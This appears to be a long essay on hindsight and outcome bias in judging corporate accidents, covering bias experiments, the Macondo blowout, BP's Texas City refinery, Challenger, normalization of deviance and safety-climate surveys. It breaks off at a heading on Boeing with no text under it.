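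Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999) used a similar design in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*. Mock jurors in the foresight group decided whether a railroad should obey an order to stop running trains on a hazardous stretch of track, and about a third thought it should. Jurors in the hindsight group learned that a train had derailed there and polluted a river, and about two-thirds found the railroad liable for punitive damages. The two groups answered different questions, but the difference is still striking because punitive damages are meant for reckless conduct, a harsher charge than misjudging a risk.

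The same pattern appears in judgments of company directors. In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability and the role of free will beliefs*, Strohmaier and colleagues (2021) found that people who knew a decision had ended badly thought the bad result was more foreseeable and the director more negligent. Judging directors is closer to reading corporate warning signs than judging physicians is, but the director in a short written case doesn't face the crowded files and competing problems that a real director does.

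Professional training does not remove the effect. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, gave 112 practising anaesthetists 21 cases from their own field in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had a second version that was identical except that the harm was permanent instead of temporary, or the reverse. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the harm changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary.

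### Near misses that look like successes

A good outcome can make a dangerous decision look fine. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. The manager's decisions were the same in every version. People judged the manager with the near miss about as favourably as the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed. They had enough information to see how close the mission had come to failing, but they credited the manager for the good luck.

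*Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* tested outcome bias outside the laboratory, among basketball coaches. As Aiyer and colleagues summarise it, coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow and uninformative. A team that wins by one point has played about as well as a team that loses by one, but its coach is less likely to look for faults. The same habit at a refinery would leave a high liquid level uncorrected as long as each start-up ended without incident.

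This makes it harder to find out how common warning signs are at firms without a disaster. Suppose a researcher collects files from 100 firms that had a disaster and 100 that did not. In each group, 40 files clearly show managers putting the schedule before safety, 40 are ambiguous, and 20 show no sign of this. The sign is equally common in both groups, so its true likelihood ratio is 1. But readers who know the outcomes might count 30 of the ambiguous files at the disaster firms as showing the sign, and only 10 at the others. They would then report the sign at 70% of disaster firms and 50% of the rest, a ratio of 1.4 produced entirely by their knowledge of the outcome. These figures are invented, but the error would run in the same direction as long as readers judge firms more harshly after a disaster than after a lucky escape, so a larger sample would not remove it.

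### When the outcome is fair evidence

It is sometimes reasonable to judge a decision by its result. In the bypass case, the reader knows everything relevant that the physician knew, but outside the laboratory, managers usually know a good deal that their critics do not. Baron and Hershey accept that a result can then be a reasonable clue to what the decision-maker knew or ignored. In their example, someone who knows only that a space shuttle was lost can reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody decided badly.

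An accident is evidence that the decision behind it was careless, but not proof. Suppose managers take 10,000 safety decisions, of which 2,000 are careless and 8,000 careful. Careless decisions lead to an accident 2% of the time and careful ones 0.5% of the time, so each kind produces 40 accidents. A critic should put the chance that a decision was careless at 20% before hearing how it turned out, and at 50% after hearing that it led to an accident. If the critic then reads a complete record of what the managers knew and why they acted, the critic should judge their care from that record, and the accident should add little or nothing more.

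In a later article, *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) applied this point to other researchers' work. According to Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticised studies that had shown people judging by outcomes without establishing that doing so was a bias. Lipshitz replied that their argument rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy that because bad decisions lead to bad results, a bad result must have come from a bad decision. The count above suggests that Hershey and Baron have the better case here. It is a fallacy to conclude that a bad result must have come from a bad decision, but the result still counts as evidence against the decision whenever careless decisions end badly more often than careful ones. Base rates determine how much it counts.

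Baron and Hershey also point out that outcomes are particularly useful as evidence when the people being judged have a reason to hide what they knew. Many companies facing a lawsuit have such a reason. If a firm has destroyed or withheld its records, a critic may have little to go on except the result. Critics have less need to rely on the outcome as the documents come out. Investigators at Texas City could read the company's own audits, so there is much less need to infer what managers knew from the explosion.

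An outcome can also be evidence about the odds. Baron and Hershey compare drawing a card from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black to drawing from an ordinary deck. Each draw from the first deck gives information about its mix, whereas a draw from the ordinary deck does not, because its mix is already known. The first accident with a new kind of aircraft or drilling rig is like a draw from the unknown deck, and it should change estimates of the risk of another. But it does not show that the people who made decisions before the accident should have known the odds.

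*Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that judges handle information about outcomes in a "scattershot fashion" and that courts have not systematically considered when an outcome is evidence of how good a decision was.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Fischhoff's second experiment showed that telling people to ignore the outcome hardly works. Kamin and Rachlinski review earlier attempts in which researchers told people about hindsight bias, urged them to try harder, made the task more personally relevant, or paid them for unbiased answers, none of which helped. In his 2025 retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff still concludes that warnings have no discernible effect.

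Making people work out how events could have gone differently has had more success. Some studies reduced the bias, but did not eliminate it, by having participants write down reasons why other outcomes might have occurred or list the facts that supported each one. Kamin and Rachlinski tried a lighter version that a court could easily adopt. A third group in the flood experiment heard the judge say that hindsight is always 20/20 and ask them to think of all the ways in which the event might have happened differently or not at all. In this group, 56% held the city liable, practically the same as the 58% among those who heard no such instruction. The researchers suggest that participants may not have done the exercise, since they didn't have to write anything down.

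The pooled evidence is discouraging too. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not show smaller effects than other studies, whereas attempts to increase it succeeded. Because this result is an average over many methods, a few methods could still work, but it does not support the idea that an ordinary reminder is enough. Conklin's *I Knew It All Along* (2022), however, describes a pre-jury instruction as promising. Given the failure in the flood experiment, such instructions need testing on evidence as long and detailed as that in a real trial.

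Asking people to consider the reasons behind a decision seems to reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues in which people judged others less by results when researchers made the decision-makers' intentions more prominent. An accident report could apply this by explaining what managers were trying to do, and what else they needed the money for, before it describes the explosion. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would change the judgments of people reading a real report.

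The surest way to avoid hindsight bias is to withhold the outcome from the people judging the decision. In a trial, one jury would decide whether the precautions were reasonable without hearing what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski think this may be the only way to eliminate the bias, but they see enormous practical difficulties. For example, jurors would guess from the lawsuit that there had been an accident. Withholding the outcome is easier in research, where readers can judge old files without knowing which firms had accidents, as a fair case-control study requires. If these readers pick out Texas City as dangerous just as often as readers who know about the explosion, then knowing about it cannot be what makes the file look bad.

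### From short cases to professional investigators

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public who spent less than an hour on a case and bore no responsibility for the answer. Professionals also show hindsight bias, as the anaesthetists did. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich's *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001) found it among judges, though Hastie and Viscusi's *What Juries Can't Do Well* (1998) found judges less prone to it than mock jurors. Experience may therefore weaken the bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's review also concluded that familiarity with a task affects the size of the bias.

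Accident investigators differ even from these professionals because they may spend months on one event, testing equipment, interviewing witnesses, and arguing over drafts with colleagues. Any of this could correct a first impression, but it could also strengthen it if everyone involved knew the outcome from the start. When Kamin and Rachlinski wrote, nobody knew how group discussion affected the bias, and their participants all answered alone.

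The experiments also test only part of what an investigator does. Every participant in the flood study received the same two exhibits and heard the same six witnesses. A real investigator chooses which files to open and whom to question. If he knows that a tower overflowed, he has good reason to look for trouble with liquid levels. This focus makes the search for a cause more efficient, but it also fills the report with signs related to the accident and leaves out others that seemed just as alarming at the time and came to nothing. Short written cases cannot measure this effect, because the experimenter decides what every participant reads.

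## What accident inquiries can and cannot establish

Accident investigators work backward from the accident. They identify its physical cause, such as a tower that overflowed or a seal that leaked, and then look for the last human action that could have prevented it. They ask why nobody took that action, then look for the reason behind each answer until they reach something like a training budget or a change of management. At each step, they usually ask whether the accident would have happened without the decision in question. Even a training budget has causes, so the chain has no natural end and investigators have to choose where to stop.

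### How working backwards shapes the evidence

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, argues that this method changes how the evidence looks. One of his examples is an airliner that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The investigators blamed the crew's errors partly on haste. The flight was running almost two hours late, and the captain had asked his first officer to keep the speed up in the descent. About ten minutes later the crew accepted a change of runway, and the first officer said they would "have to scramble to get down". Dekker points out that the investigators picked such remarks from more than half an hour of flying, in which the pilots said and did much else. Haste may well have mattered, but a crew that landed safely after a late departure might have said the same things, and nobody would have transcribed them.

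Asking what would have prevented the accident also makes continuous work look like a series of decisions, each of which somebody got wrong. Dekker objects that the people involved often didn't see a decision to make. They carried on because nothing they had noticed gave them a reason to stop. A list of missed chances can help people redesign the equipment, but it doesn't explain why those involved acted as they did.

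Investigators compare what people did with the written rules and find differences. Dekker argues that they nearly always will, because practice departs from procedure in ordinary work too. Reiman and Rollenhagen agree, citing research in which maintenance workers at nuclear power plants constantly adjusted the rules, and sometimes broke them, to get the job done. A broken rule in an accident report is therefore weak evidence until somebody finds out how often people broke it when nothing went wrong.

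How far investigators pursue their questions depends on what they believe causes accidents. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight used what the researchers call complex linear models, in which several causes combine along a path that leads to the accident. The manuals generally directed attention to people, technology, organisation and information. The researchers concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the model's assumptions, and that these causes then become the problems to fix. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, adds that users of such models rarely recognise them as models.

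Reiman and Rollenhagen describe a Swedish study in which investigators in some industries, such as rail, were more inclined to blame individual error, while those in others paid more attention to the circumstances. The accidents may also have differed, so the study doesn't prove that the investigators' beliefs produced their findings. But if a manual has a heading for organisational pressure, investigators who use it will probably find something to put there. The manuals may therefore explain some of the agreement between accident reports on cost cutting and haste.

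Dekker's remedy is to reconstruct events as they appeared to the people involved. Investigators should first describe the events in the plain language of the trade. For each stretch of time, they should work out what the instruments showed, how much of it people could have noticed while busy with other tasks, and what those people were trying to achieve. Only then should investigators apply psychological terms such as "loss of situation awareness", and they should tie each term to a specific piece of the record. The method is based on local rationality, the principle that what people do makes sense to them at the time, given what they know and want.

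This advice helps explain why somebody acted, but it is less useful for judging whether they acted well, because a careless manager's choices also make sense to him. Even a perfect reconstruction of what happened in one cockpit would not show how many other crews had flown the same way and landed safely.

### Macondo: nine decisions on a late well

By April 2010 the Macondo well was nearly six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget, according to the report of the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. The delay gives every shortcut an obvious motive. The commission listed nine risky decisions, seven of which had saved time, and judged that a less risky alternative had existed for each of the nine.

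Seven out of nine is not strong evidence that the schedule drove the work, because the commission picked the nine decisions partly for their potential to save time. It presented them as examples of decisions that had increased risk "while potentially saving time". The list leaves out any quick decisions that did no harm and any slow ones that caused harm.

Motive is even harder to establish. The commission wrote in a footnote that it could not tell whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper. At an earlier hearing, its members had gone further, saying they did not believe that individual BP workers had put profit over safety. ProPublica found it unclear how they had reached that view, given how much time and money the decisions had saved. That complaint was fair, but the savings alone cannot prove what anyone intended.

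A better test of the list is to ask which decisions a competent outsider would have found odd before the blowout. Two stand out. The first concerned the spacer, a fluid the crew pumped into the well to separate the heavy drilling mud from the seawater that would replace it. BP had made the spacer from leftover materials to avoid having to dispose of them. Nobody at BP or on the rig had used such a mixture before, and nobody had fully tested it.

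The other was the plan to set a cement plug 3,300 feet below the seabed. Federal rules normally allowed no more than 1,000 feet, and BP produced no evidence that any operator had ever set one that deep in seawater. A government official approved the plan in less than 90 minutes.

Neither oddity, the deep plug or the spacer, fits the story of a rushed crew especially well. The commission could not tell whether the deep plug had saved time, and BP said it set the plug there to protect another piece of equipment. The spacer did save time, but its appeal was that it avoided a disposal problem. An outsider who knew only that the well was behind schedule would have had no particular reason to ask about either.

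To judge most of the other seven decisions, a reader would need to know how often crews elsewhere made the same choices, such as pumping cement before the final laboratory results arrived or skipping the test that checks the cement afterwards. BP offered a count of this kind for a decision that is not among the nine, its choice to line the well with a "long string", a continuous pipe from the wellhead to the bottom. The main alternative would have cost $7 million to $10 million more. Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010) quotes the commission's deputy chief counsel as saying that the long string in itself "is not a problem".

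BP reported that 57% of 113 wells drilled in the area had used a long string, a type of well lining. In *Our Analysis of BP's Bly Report*, an investment analyst's reading of BP's internal investigation, Morningstar objected that 35 of those wells were BP's own and that only 28 of the other 78, or 36%, had used a long string. The two figures must rest on different definitions, because even if all 35 BP wells had used one, the total would be only 56%. Morningstar seems to have left wells that combined a long string with other kinds of lining out of its long-string count.

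The design was common by either figure. If 57% of wells had it, a well with the design would have at most 1.75 times the average blowout risk, even if every well that ever blew out had used it. Morningstar's correction is still useful because it shows how much the choice of comparison group can change the answer.

Experts also disagreed about BP's late changes of plan. In a report on the blowout, the National Academies called it "not unusual" to adapt a well plan during drilling, provided engineers keep sufficient margins of safety. Cappiello and Borenstein (2010), in *Experts*, reported that investigators and panel members considered the last-minute changes unusual for deep water.

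These judgments may concern different changes. Engineers often have to revise a well's design when they meet unexpected rock pressures. At Macondo, the procedure for closing up the well also changed repeatedly in its final week. On 12 April the plan was to set the plug less than 1,000 feet below the seabed. On 14 April an engineer proposed setting it in mud, before the crew brought in any seawater. By 20 April the plan was to set the plug deeper, after seawater had replaced the mud above it. The commission found no sign of a formal review of these changes.

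In their separate *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), the commission's lawyers described a focus on saving rig time as common in the offshore industry. They charged that BP had no system for checking that the quicker option was as safe as the slower one. Lacking such a system is a more specific warning sign than being behind schedule, and it might distinguish BP from other operators. But the lawyers limited their findings on management to the Macondo well.

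The commission's example of a good safety culture was what the chief executives of ExxonMobil and Shell had described at a hearing. Those companies may well have been better run, but chief executives' descriptions of their own companies are much weaker evidence than the thousands of pages of documents and hundreds of interviews the commission had on the spill.

### Texas City and BP's other four refineries

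The U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticised BP for relying on its low rate of personal injuries at Texas City, and for cutting costs and pressing for production there. Counting injuries such as falls and cuts does little to help managers judge process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

A business school can describe cost cutting very differently from an accident inquiry. In a teaching case, MIT Sloan (2024) writes that BP's fortunes improved measurably from the mid-1990s, with a "streamlined workforce" and a growth strategy built on mergers. BP acquired the Texas City refinery through its 1998 merger with Amoco, and the Board treated the cuts that followed there as part of the cause of 15 deaths. Both descriptions can be accurate, because cutting staff may improve profits across a company and still leave one control room dangerously short of people.

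The Board also found that the open drum from which the liquid erupted had had eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. Two involved fires, and in the other six the drum released vapour that could have exploded if ignited. These near misses are much better evidence of danger than a budget cut, because they involved the same equipment and kind of release. Anyone at the refinery could have counted them in 2004. They also show how hard it would have been to predict the date of a deadly explosion, since the drum had repeatedly released flammable vapour without one.

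The Baker Panel, led by James Baker, examined all five of BP's U.S. refineries but, unlike the Board, did not investigate the causes of the explosion. The other four, besides the site of the explosion, were Carson in California, Cherry Point in Washington, Toledo in Ohio and Whiting in Indiana. Some managed process safety far better than others, but the panel found similar weaknesses at all five, including poor operating discipline and a tolerance of serious departures from safe practice.

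Five BP refineries shared the weaknesses, and one of them had the explosion. If the weaknesses were already there in 2004, an outsider could have learned from them to worry about BP's refineries, but not which of the five to worry about most. Differences in how severe the weaknesses were might have narrowed the choice, though the panel assessed the refineries knowing where the explosion had happened.

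The absence of an explosion at four of the refineries does not prove that the weaknesses were harmless either. If the weaknesses raised a refinery's yearly risk tenfold, from 0.2% to 2%, each of the five would still have a 98% chance of getting through the next year without an explosion. It is also unclear how long to wait before calling a refinery a false positive. A fire at Toledo killed two workers in 2022, when BP was still running the refinery, but the panel's findings were 15 years old by then.

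The panel inspected only BP's refineries, so its finding cannot show whether the weaknesses were specific to BP or common to refineries in general.

### *Challenger*: one set of records, two accounts

The Rogers Commission called the decision to launch *Challenger* flawed. It concluded that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had urged Thiokol's managers to withdraw their advice against launching, and that they did so to accommodate a major customer. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers still opposed it. The commission also faulted NASA and Thiokol for gradually increasing the amount of O-ring damage they considered acceptable as damaged rings came back from one flight after another.

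The Challenger commission added a comparison group, which inquiries can seldom do. On the night before the launch, managers and engineers had compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage. Some of these flights had been cold and some warm, so they saw no pattern. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found that damage had occurred on three of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66 degrees Fahrenheit or higher, and on all four flights at 63 degrees or lower. By considering only damaged flights, the managers and engineers had selected on the outcome and missed the best evidence they had.

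That comparison was possible because the shuttle had flown 24 times and engineers had examined the boosters afterwards. It linked cold to damage but not to the loss of a shuttle, since all four of the cold flights had landed safely.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same history for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and judged the people involved differently. She first suspected misconduct, partly because managers had repeatedly waived a formal launch constraint. She then learned that waivers were an ordinary NASA procedure with their own paperwork and reviews. She concluded that the managers were mostly following the rules, and that the danger grew under those rules.

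Vaughan argued that the signals of danger had looked mixed, weak or routine to the people who received them. A flight with damage might be followed by several without. The severe damage in January 1985 came after unusually cold weather in Florida, which seemed unlikely to return. Later that year, damage became so frequent that engineers expected it. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study that found erosion of the main O-rings on 14 of the 24 previous missions, including nine of the last ten. The shuttle returned from all 14, so erosion had been a false positive each time if taken as a prediction that the shuttle would be lost. The Rogers Commission's temperature comparison used a narrower count of damage.

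### Normalization of deviance

Vaughan called what happened normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because none has yet ended badly. She described a cycle in which a flight or test produces a sign of danger and engineers formally acknowledge that the risk has risen. They then review the evidence and conclude that the risk is acceptable, and the shuttle flies. If it returns safely, the flight becomes part of the evidence at the next review. The standard can shift a long way without anyone deciding to abandon it, because each review compares the latest damage with the damage that engineers have already accepted.

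One of the managers responsible for the boosters later said that because NASA had accepted and expected erosion, there was "no significant difference in risk from previous launches". Sedlar and colleagues describe a similar history behind the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions, and only months before the accident NASA had downgraded the problem from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item". During the launch on 16 January, a piece of foam punctured the wing, and the shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February.

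Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, would have said that Vaughan's account does little to excuse the decision to launch. In an appendix to the commission's report, he described how officials had dealt with a ring that had eroded to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so they spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all. He took any erosion as a clue that something was wrong, and said nobody understood the process well enough to know that it would stop at a third next time.

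Vaughan persuasively explains why the reasoning seemed sound to people inside NASA, and Feynman is also persuasive about why it was flawed. Even without the disaster, Feynman's criticism would have been just as valid after any of the 14 flights that returned with eroded O-rings, which makes it a useful model for judging decisions at companies.

Normalization of deviance is hard to use as a warning sign. A company that relaxes a limit after several safe years may be drifting towards an accident, or it may have learned that the limit was too strict. The memos and the run of good results would look much the same in both cases. To tell them apart, somebody has to find out whether the company understands why nothing has gone wrong and has tested how much margin is left. That takes technical knowledge and access, which journalists and investors rarely have.

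The idea has spread beyond NASA. Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 studies that applied it to high-risk industries, including oil and gas, rail, nuclear power and healthcare. They class 13 of these as conceptual. Most of the others start from accidents, other failures or malpractice claims, while a few draw on interviews or observation of people at work. As the review describes them, none compared organisations that had accidents with those that did not.

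Production pressure was one of the most consistent themes across the 33 studies. Because this literature draws so heavily on failures, the finding shows what researchers find after failures, and perhaps what they look for. It cannot show that the pressure was lower where nothing went wrong. Some of the studies suggest that deviance is ordinary. According to one, on process safety in the oil and gas industry, shortcuts rarely lead to serious trouble. Another found that drivers on some rail journeys routinely travel the whole way under cautionary signals. Sedlar and colleagues describe the model they built from this material as preliminary and untested.

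### Documents that hindsight cannot rewrite

Much of the evidence that inquiries use predates the accident, which is a strong defence against the charge of hindsight bias, because knowing the outcome cannot change what people had already written. On 17 April, three days before the Macondo blowout, John Guide, who managed BP's operations on the well, complained by e-mail that worries among the engineering leadership were "driving chaos" and asked his superior, "What is my authority?" BP had reorganised the team earlier that month. The e-mail establishes that Guide was confused at the time, regardless of the blowout that followed.

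Statements made afterwards need more caution. During a crucial pressure test on the day of the blowout, BP's supervisors on the rig accepted a theory called the "bladder effect" to explain alarming readings. Less than a week later, one of them set out the theory in an e-mail. Pat O'Bryan, a BP vice president who had been visiting the rig during the test, replied with several rows of question marks. The commission's lawyers inferred that events would probably have gone differently if the supervisor had raised the theory with O'Bryan on 20 April. They may be right, and every expert they spoke to rejected the theory. But O'Bryan already knew about the blowout when he replied.

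Genuine documents can still mislead because of how they were selected. Guide's e-mail shows what he thought at the time, but not how unusual his confusion was. Brett Cocales's "who cares" message from the day before has the same limitation.

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who has written books on both Texas City and Macondo, adds that we can learn from single disasters because they expose mechanisms. In *Failure to Learn* (2008), he traced the Texas City explosion partly to how BP paid and organised its managers. Their bonuses depended heavily on financial results and less on safety, which was measured mostly by personal injuries. The company's decentralised structure also left its process safety specialists with little influence. A manager in that position has good reason to cut costs rather than replace a drum that has never killed anyone. The same reasoning would apply at another company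 with the same bonuses, even if nobody had counted how many such companies there are.

Hopkins had found a similar preoccupation with personal injuries at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, where an explosion killed two workers in 1998. Finding the same mechanism behind two disasters makes it more credible as a cause. But because both cases are disasters, they provide little evidence about how often companies with the same habits avoid disaster.

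The Macondo inquiry found one comparable event that ended well. In December 2009, gas entered a North Sea well while the crew of another Transocean rig was replacing mud with seawater. As at Macondo, the crew had tested the only barrier and declared it sound. Mud spewed onto the rig floor, but this crew closed the well in time. Transocean argued that the incident had no bearing on Macondo, because it happened at a different stage of work and a different kind of barrier had failed. The commission called those differences largely cosmetic, and its view is more convincing, since both crews relied on a single barrier that had supposedly passed its test. The near miss supports the commission's account of how such a blowout develops, but it remains unknown how often crews relied on a single barrier in this way without any gas entering the well.

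A careful inquiry can also find no support for a suspected cause. The commission's lawyers found no reason to believe that poor maintenance had contributed to the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout, apart from possible problems with the blowout preventer, the valve assembly meant to seal the well in an emergency. Neglected maintenance would have fitted easily into a story about saving money, and the lawyers did find that Transocean's maintenance system had confused the crew and that the rig had never been in dry dock.

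An inquiry can establish that a warning sign was present and, where the evidence is good, how it contributed to the accident, but not how rare the sign was. Without knowing that, nobody can work out how well the sign predicts accidents. BP tried to supply this missing evidence with its count of 113 neighbouring wells, although the count was self-serving and open to dispute.

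## Surveys and complaints recorded before and after accidents

Staff at a site have occasionally answered a safety questionnaire shortly before a serious accident there. Hindsight cannot have affected their answers, so researchers can compare what staff said beforehand with what investigators said later.

### Snorre A before and after the blowout

Snorre A is an oil and gas platform off the coast of Norway. In 2004 its operator, Statoil, lost control of a well there during work to reuse the well's slot, and a cloud of gas engulfed the platform but did not ignite. Helicopters took most of the staff to nearby platforms, while about 35 people stayed behind and eventually stopped the flow by pumping drilling mud into the well (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008).

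The year before the blowout, staff had answered a survey about the platform's safety culture, meaning the shared attitudes and habits that shape how an organisation deals with danger. Antonsen (2009), in *Assessing safety culture*, compared the results with the reports of two investigations into the blowout, and the descriptions clashed. According to Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, Antonsen found an inverse relationship between the survey results and the investigators' findings, and concluded that such surveys have limited predictive value.

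The survey may have missed the problems. It used a five-point scale, and an employee who ticks "agree" beside a general statement about safety is probably not thinking of a particular well. Few employees who answered in 2003 could have known how their colleagues would plan a job in 2004. The investigators had better evidence because they could examine that job directly.

The investigators may also have exaggerated. They knew how close the platform had come to disaster, and since 2001 Norwegian petroleum regulations had included a provision on "health, safety and environment culture", under which they could list anything they disliked. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of how Norwegian regulators and companies use the concept, warns that blaming culture can make investigators stop looking for causes too early. It also describes reports that use "poor culture"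 to explain widespread rule-breaking. But the crew on Snorre A broke several safety regulations to restore power and save the platform, so rule-breaking there was not simply a sign of bad attitudes.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Hindsight can't create a flaw in a written well plan, but it can easily bias a judgment about the culture of a whole platform. The culture may also have changed in the year between the survey and the blowout. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because the survey and the investigations used different methods. Giving staff the same questionnaire after the blowout would have shown how much their views had changed. An equally thorough investigation of a platform with similar ratings and no blowout would have shown whether investigators find a poor culture on any platform they examine closely.

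The blowout alone does not prove that the survey was useless. Suppose half of all platforms are rated good and half poor, and the poorly rated ones have twice the risk of a blowout. A third of all blowouts would then happen on platforms with good ratings. Antonsen's better evidence is that the investigators' description of the platform conflicted with the survey results.

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues repeated his comparison with a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. In 2013 they surveyed its 76 members, and 31 replied. Each of the 28 questions offered five descriptions of working life, in random order, and respondents chose the one closest to their own. A few weeks later, at the end of a training mission, a taxiing helicopter struck a light post with its rotor blades. The survey had suggested that the squadron was very mature in how it balanced safety against the mission and in how it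 handled rule-breaking, but the accident investigators named both as causes.

The researchers conclude that if the survey predicted anything, it was the opposite of what its findings suggested. One rotor strike is weak evidence for that conclusion. The answers were also less reassuring than the overall rating, since 32% of respondents chose a description in which people broke rules for operational advantage. A commander who had seen that figure might have asked about it. The researchers also matched the investigators' findings to the survey questions after the accident, when they already knew what both contained.

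### Fear of a catastrophe at Texas City

At the Texas City refinery, the evidence from before the 2005 explosion is consistent with the evidence from after it. After a fatal accident in September 2004, the refinery's manager, Don Parus, commissioned a survey of workers that is now usually called the Telos survey. ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture* reports that he wanted the "brutal facts" about their attitudes. He had the results in January 2005, two months before the explosion, which killed 15 people.

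In the survey, workers ranked "making money" as management's top priority and "people" as its lowest. In written comments, many complained of pressure to keep production going and of maintenance that managers had put off for years. PBS (2010), which calls the survey a safety audit, quotes its finding of an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents".

In June 2005, after the explosion, an audit team listed about 50 problems for the refinery's managers to fix. ISHN found the review surprisingly scathing, given that ten of the 17 team members were senior managers from BP's other refineries or its headquarters. The auditors knew about the explosion, but the workers had answered the survey before it happened, so hindsight about it cannot explain their fear.

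The Telos survey was conducted before the disaster, but the employees who answered it already knew about the fatal accident in September, and some of their fear may have been a response to that death. The fear would still be reasonable, since a death at work is evidence about how safe the workplace is, though the survey can't show how afraid they had been in the summer of 2004, before the accident.

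The survey is better evidence of danger than a budget cut because refinery workers see the equipment every day and can tell when it is in poor repair. But its value as a warning depends on how workers elsewhere would have answered. The word "exceptional" implies a comparison, and a figure from another refinery would have let readers check it.

The best comparison site would have been a refinery of similar age and size that had also had a recent death, which would have helped to separate the effect of the September accident from everything else that worried the staff. A single site could have shown which answers were ordinary, though it could not have provided a likelihood ratio. Workers at many companies would presumably rank making money first, but far fewer may go to work fearing an explosion.

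The United Steelworkers, a union that represents refinery workers, later surveyed conditions at other American refineries for *Beyond Texas City* (2007). By then everyone who answered knew what had happened at Texas City, so their answers could not replace a comparison made in January 2005.

### Poor ratings before and after injuries

Researchers have more evidence on everyday injuries. They usually measure safety climate, which means employees' perceptions of their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices, and check whether poor ratings go with more injuries. Many count the injuries first and survey employees afterwards, so a worker who has just seen a colleague hurt may rate the employer lower because of it.

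Surveying staff after an accident can make a worthless rating look predictive. Suppose staff at half of all sites rate safety as poor, but these sites have no more accidents than the others. Ten sites then have an accident, five with poor ratings and five with good ones. After the accidents, staff at three of the five sites with good ratings change their rating to poor. A survey would now find poor ratings at eight of the ten accident sites and at half of the rest, for an apparent likelihood ratio of 1.6, compared with 1 before the accidents. Staff at those three sites may have been right to change their minds, but they did so only after the accident, so their poor ratings could not have served as a warning.

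Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled earlier studies and separated them by whether the safety climate ratings or the injuries came first. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with a negative figure here meaning that better ratings go with fewer injuries. For groups such as work crews or whole sites, the correlation was −0.29 between injuries and later ratings, and −0.24 between ratings and later injuries.

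The gap is what we would expect if injuries lower ratings, but it is too small to prove much. Beus and colleagues call it "very small". They had only 10 results of the first kind and 11 of the second, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. They cite an earlier meta-analysis by Clarke that found the opposite order, with −0.22 when injuries came first and −0.33 when the survey came first. Clarke mixed individuals' ratings with those of groups, which may explain some of the difference.

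The surveys also differed. Some asked how dangerous the job was, which is a poor measure of an employer, since firefighting is dangerous however careful the managers are. In the group studies that counted injuries first, an average of 28% of survey questions were about something other than safety climate, compared with 4% in those that started with the survey. Among the studies that counted injuries first, surveys with more of these questions tended to show stronger correlations. That alone could explain the gap between −0.29 and −0.24.

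Surveys taken after accidents can overstate how well safety climate predicts injuries, but nobody has established by how much. Of the 53 results that Beus and colleagues collected, 42 came from studies that counted injuries before surveying safety climate, and most of those studies still treated safety climate as the predictor.

The correlation of −0.24 is the fairer test because those surveys came before the injuries. Suppose half of all sites have poor ratings and half go on to have many injuries. With that correlation, 62% of the poorly rated sites would have many injuries, compared with 38% of the well-rated ones. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.6, which is useful but modest.

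Ratings of managers' commitment to safety did somewhat better, correlating at −0.30 with later injuries, and were the only part of the surveys that predicted injuries consistently across studies. The Telos question about what mattered to management is similar to these ratings. Predictions were weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, so an old survey is less reliable.

The true relationship may be stronger than these figures suggest. Beus and colleagues mention a U.S. government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because employees fear punishment. If workers hide the most injuries at the worst-run sites, those sites will look safer than they are, and their poor ratings will look like false alarms. But all of these figures concern personal injuries, and BP's low injury rate at Texas City was a poor guide to the danger of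 an explosion.

### Complaints about Boeing before and after the door-plug blowout

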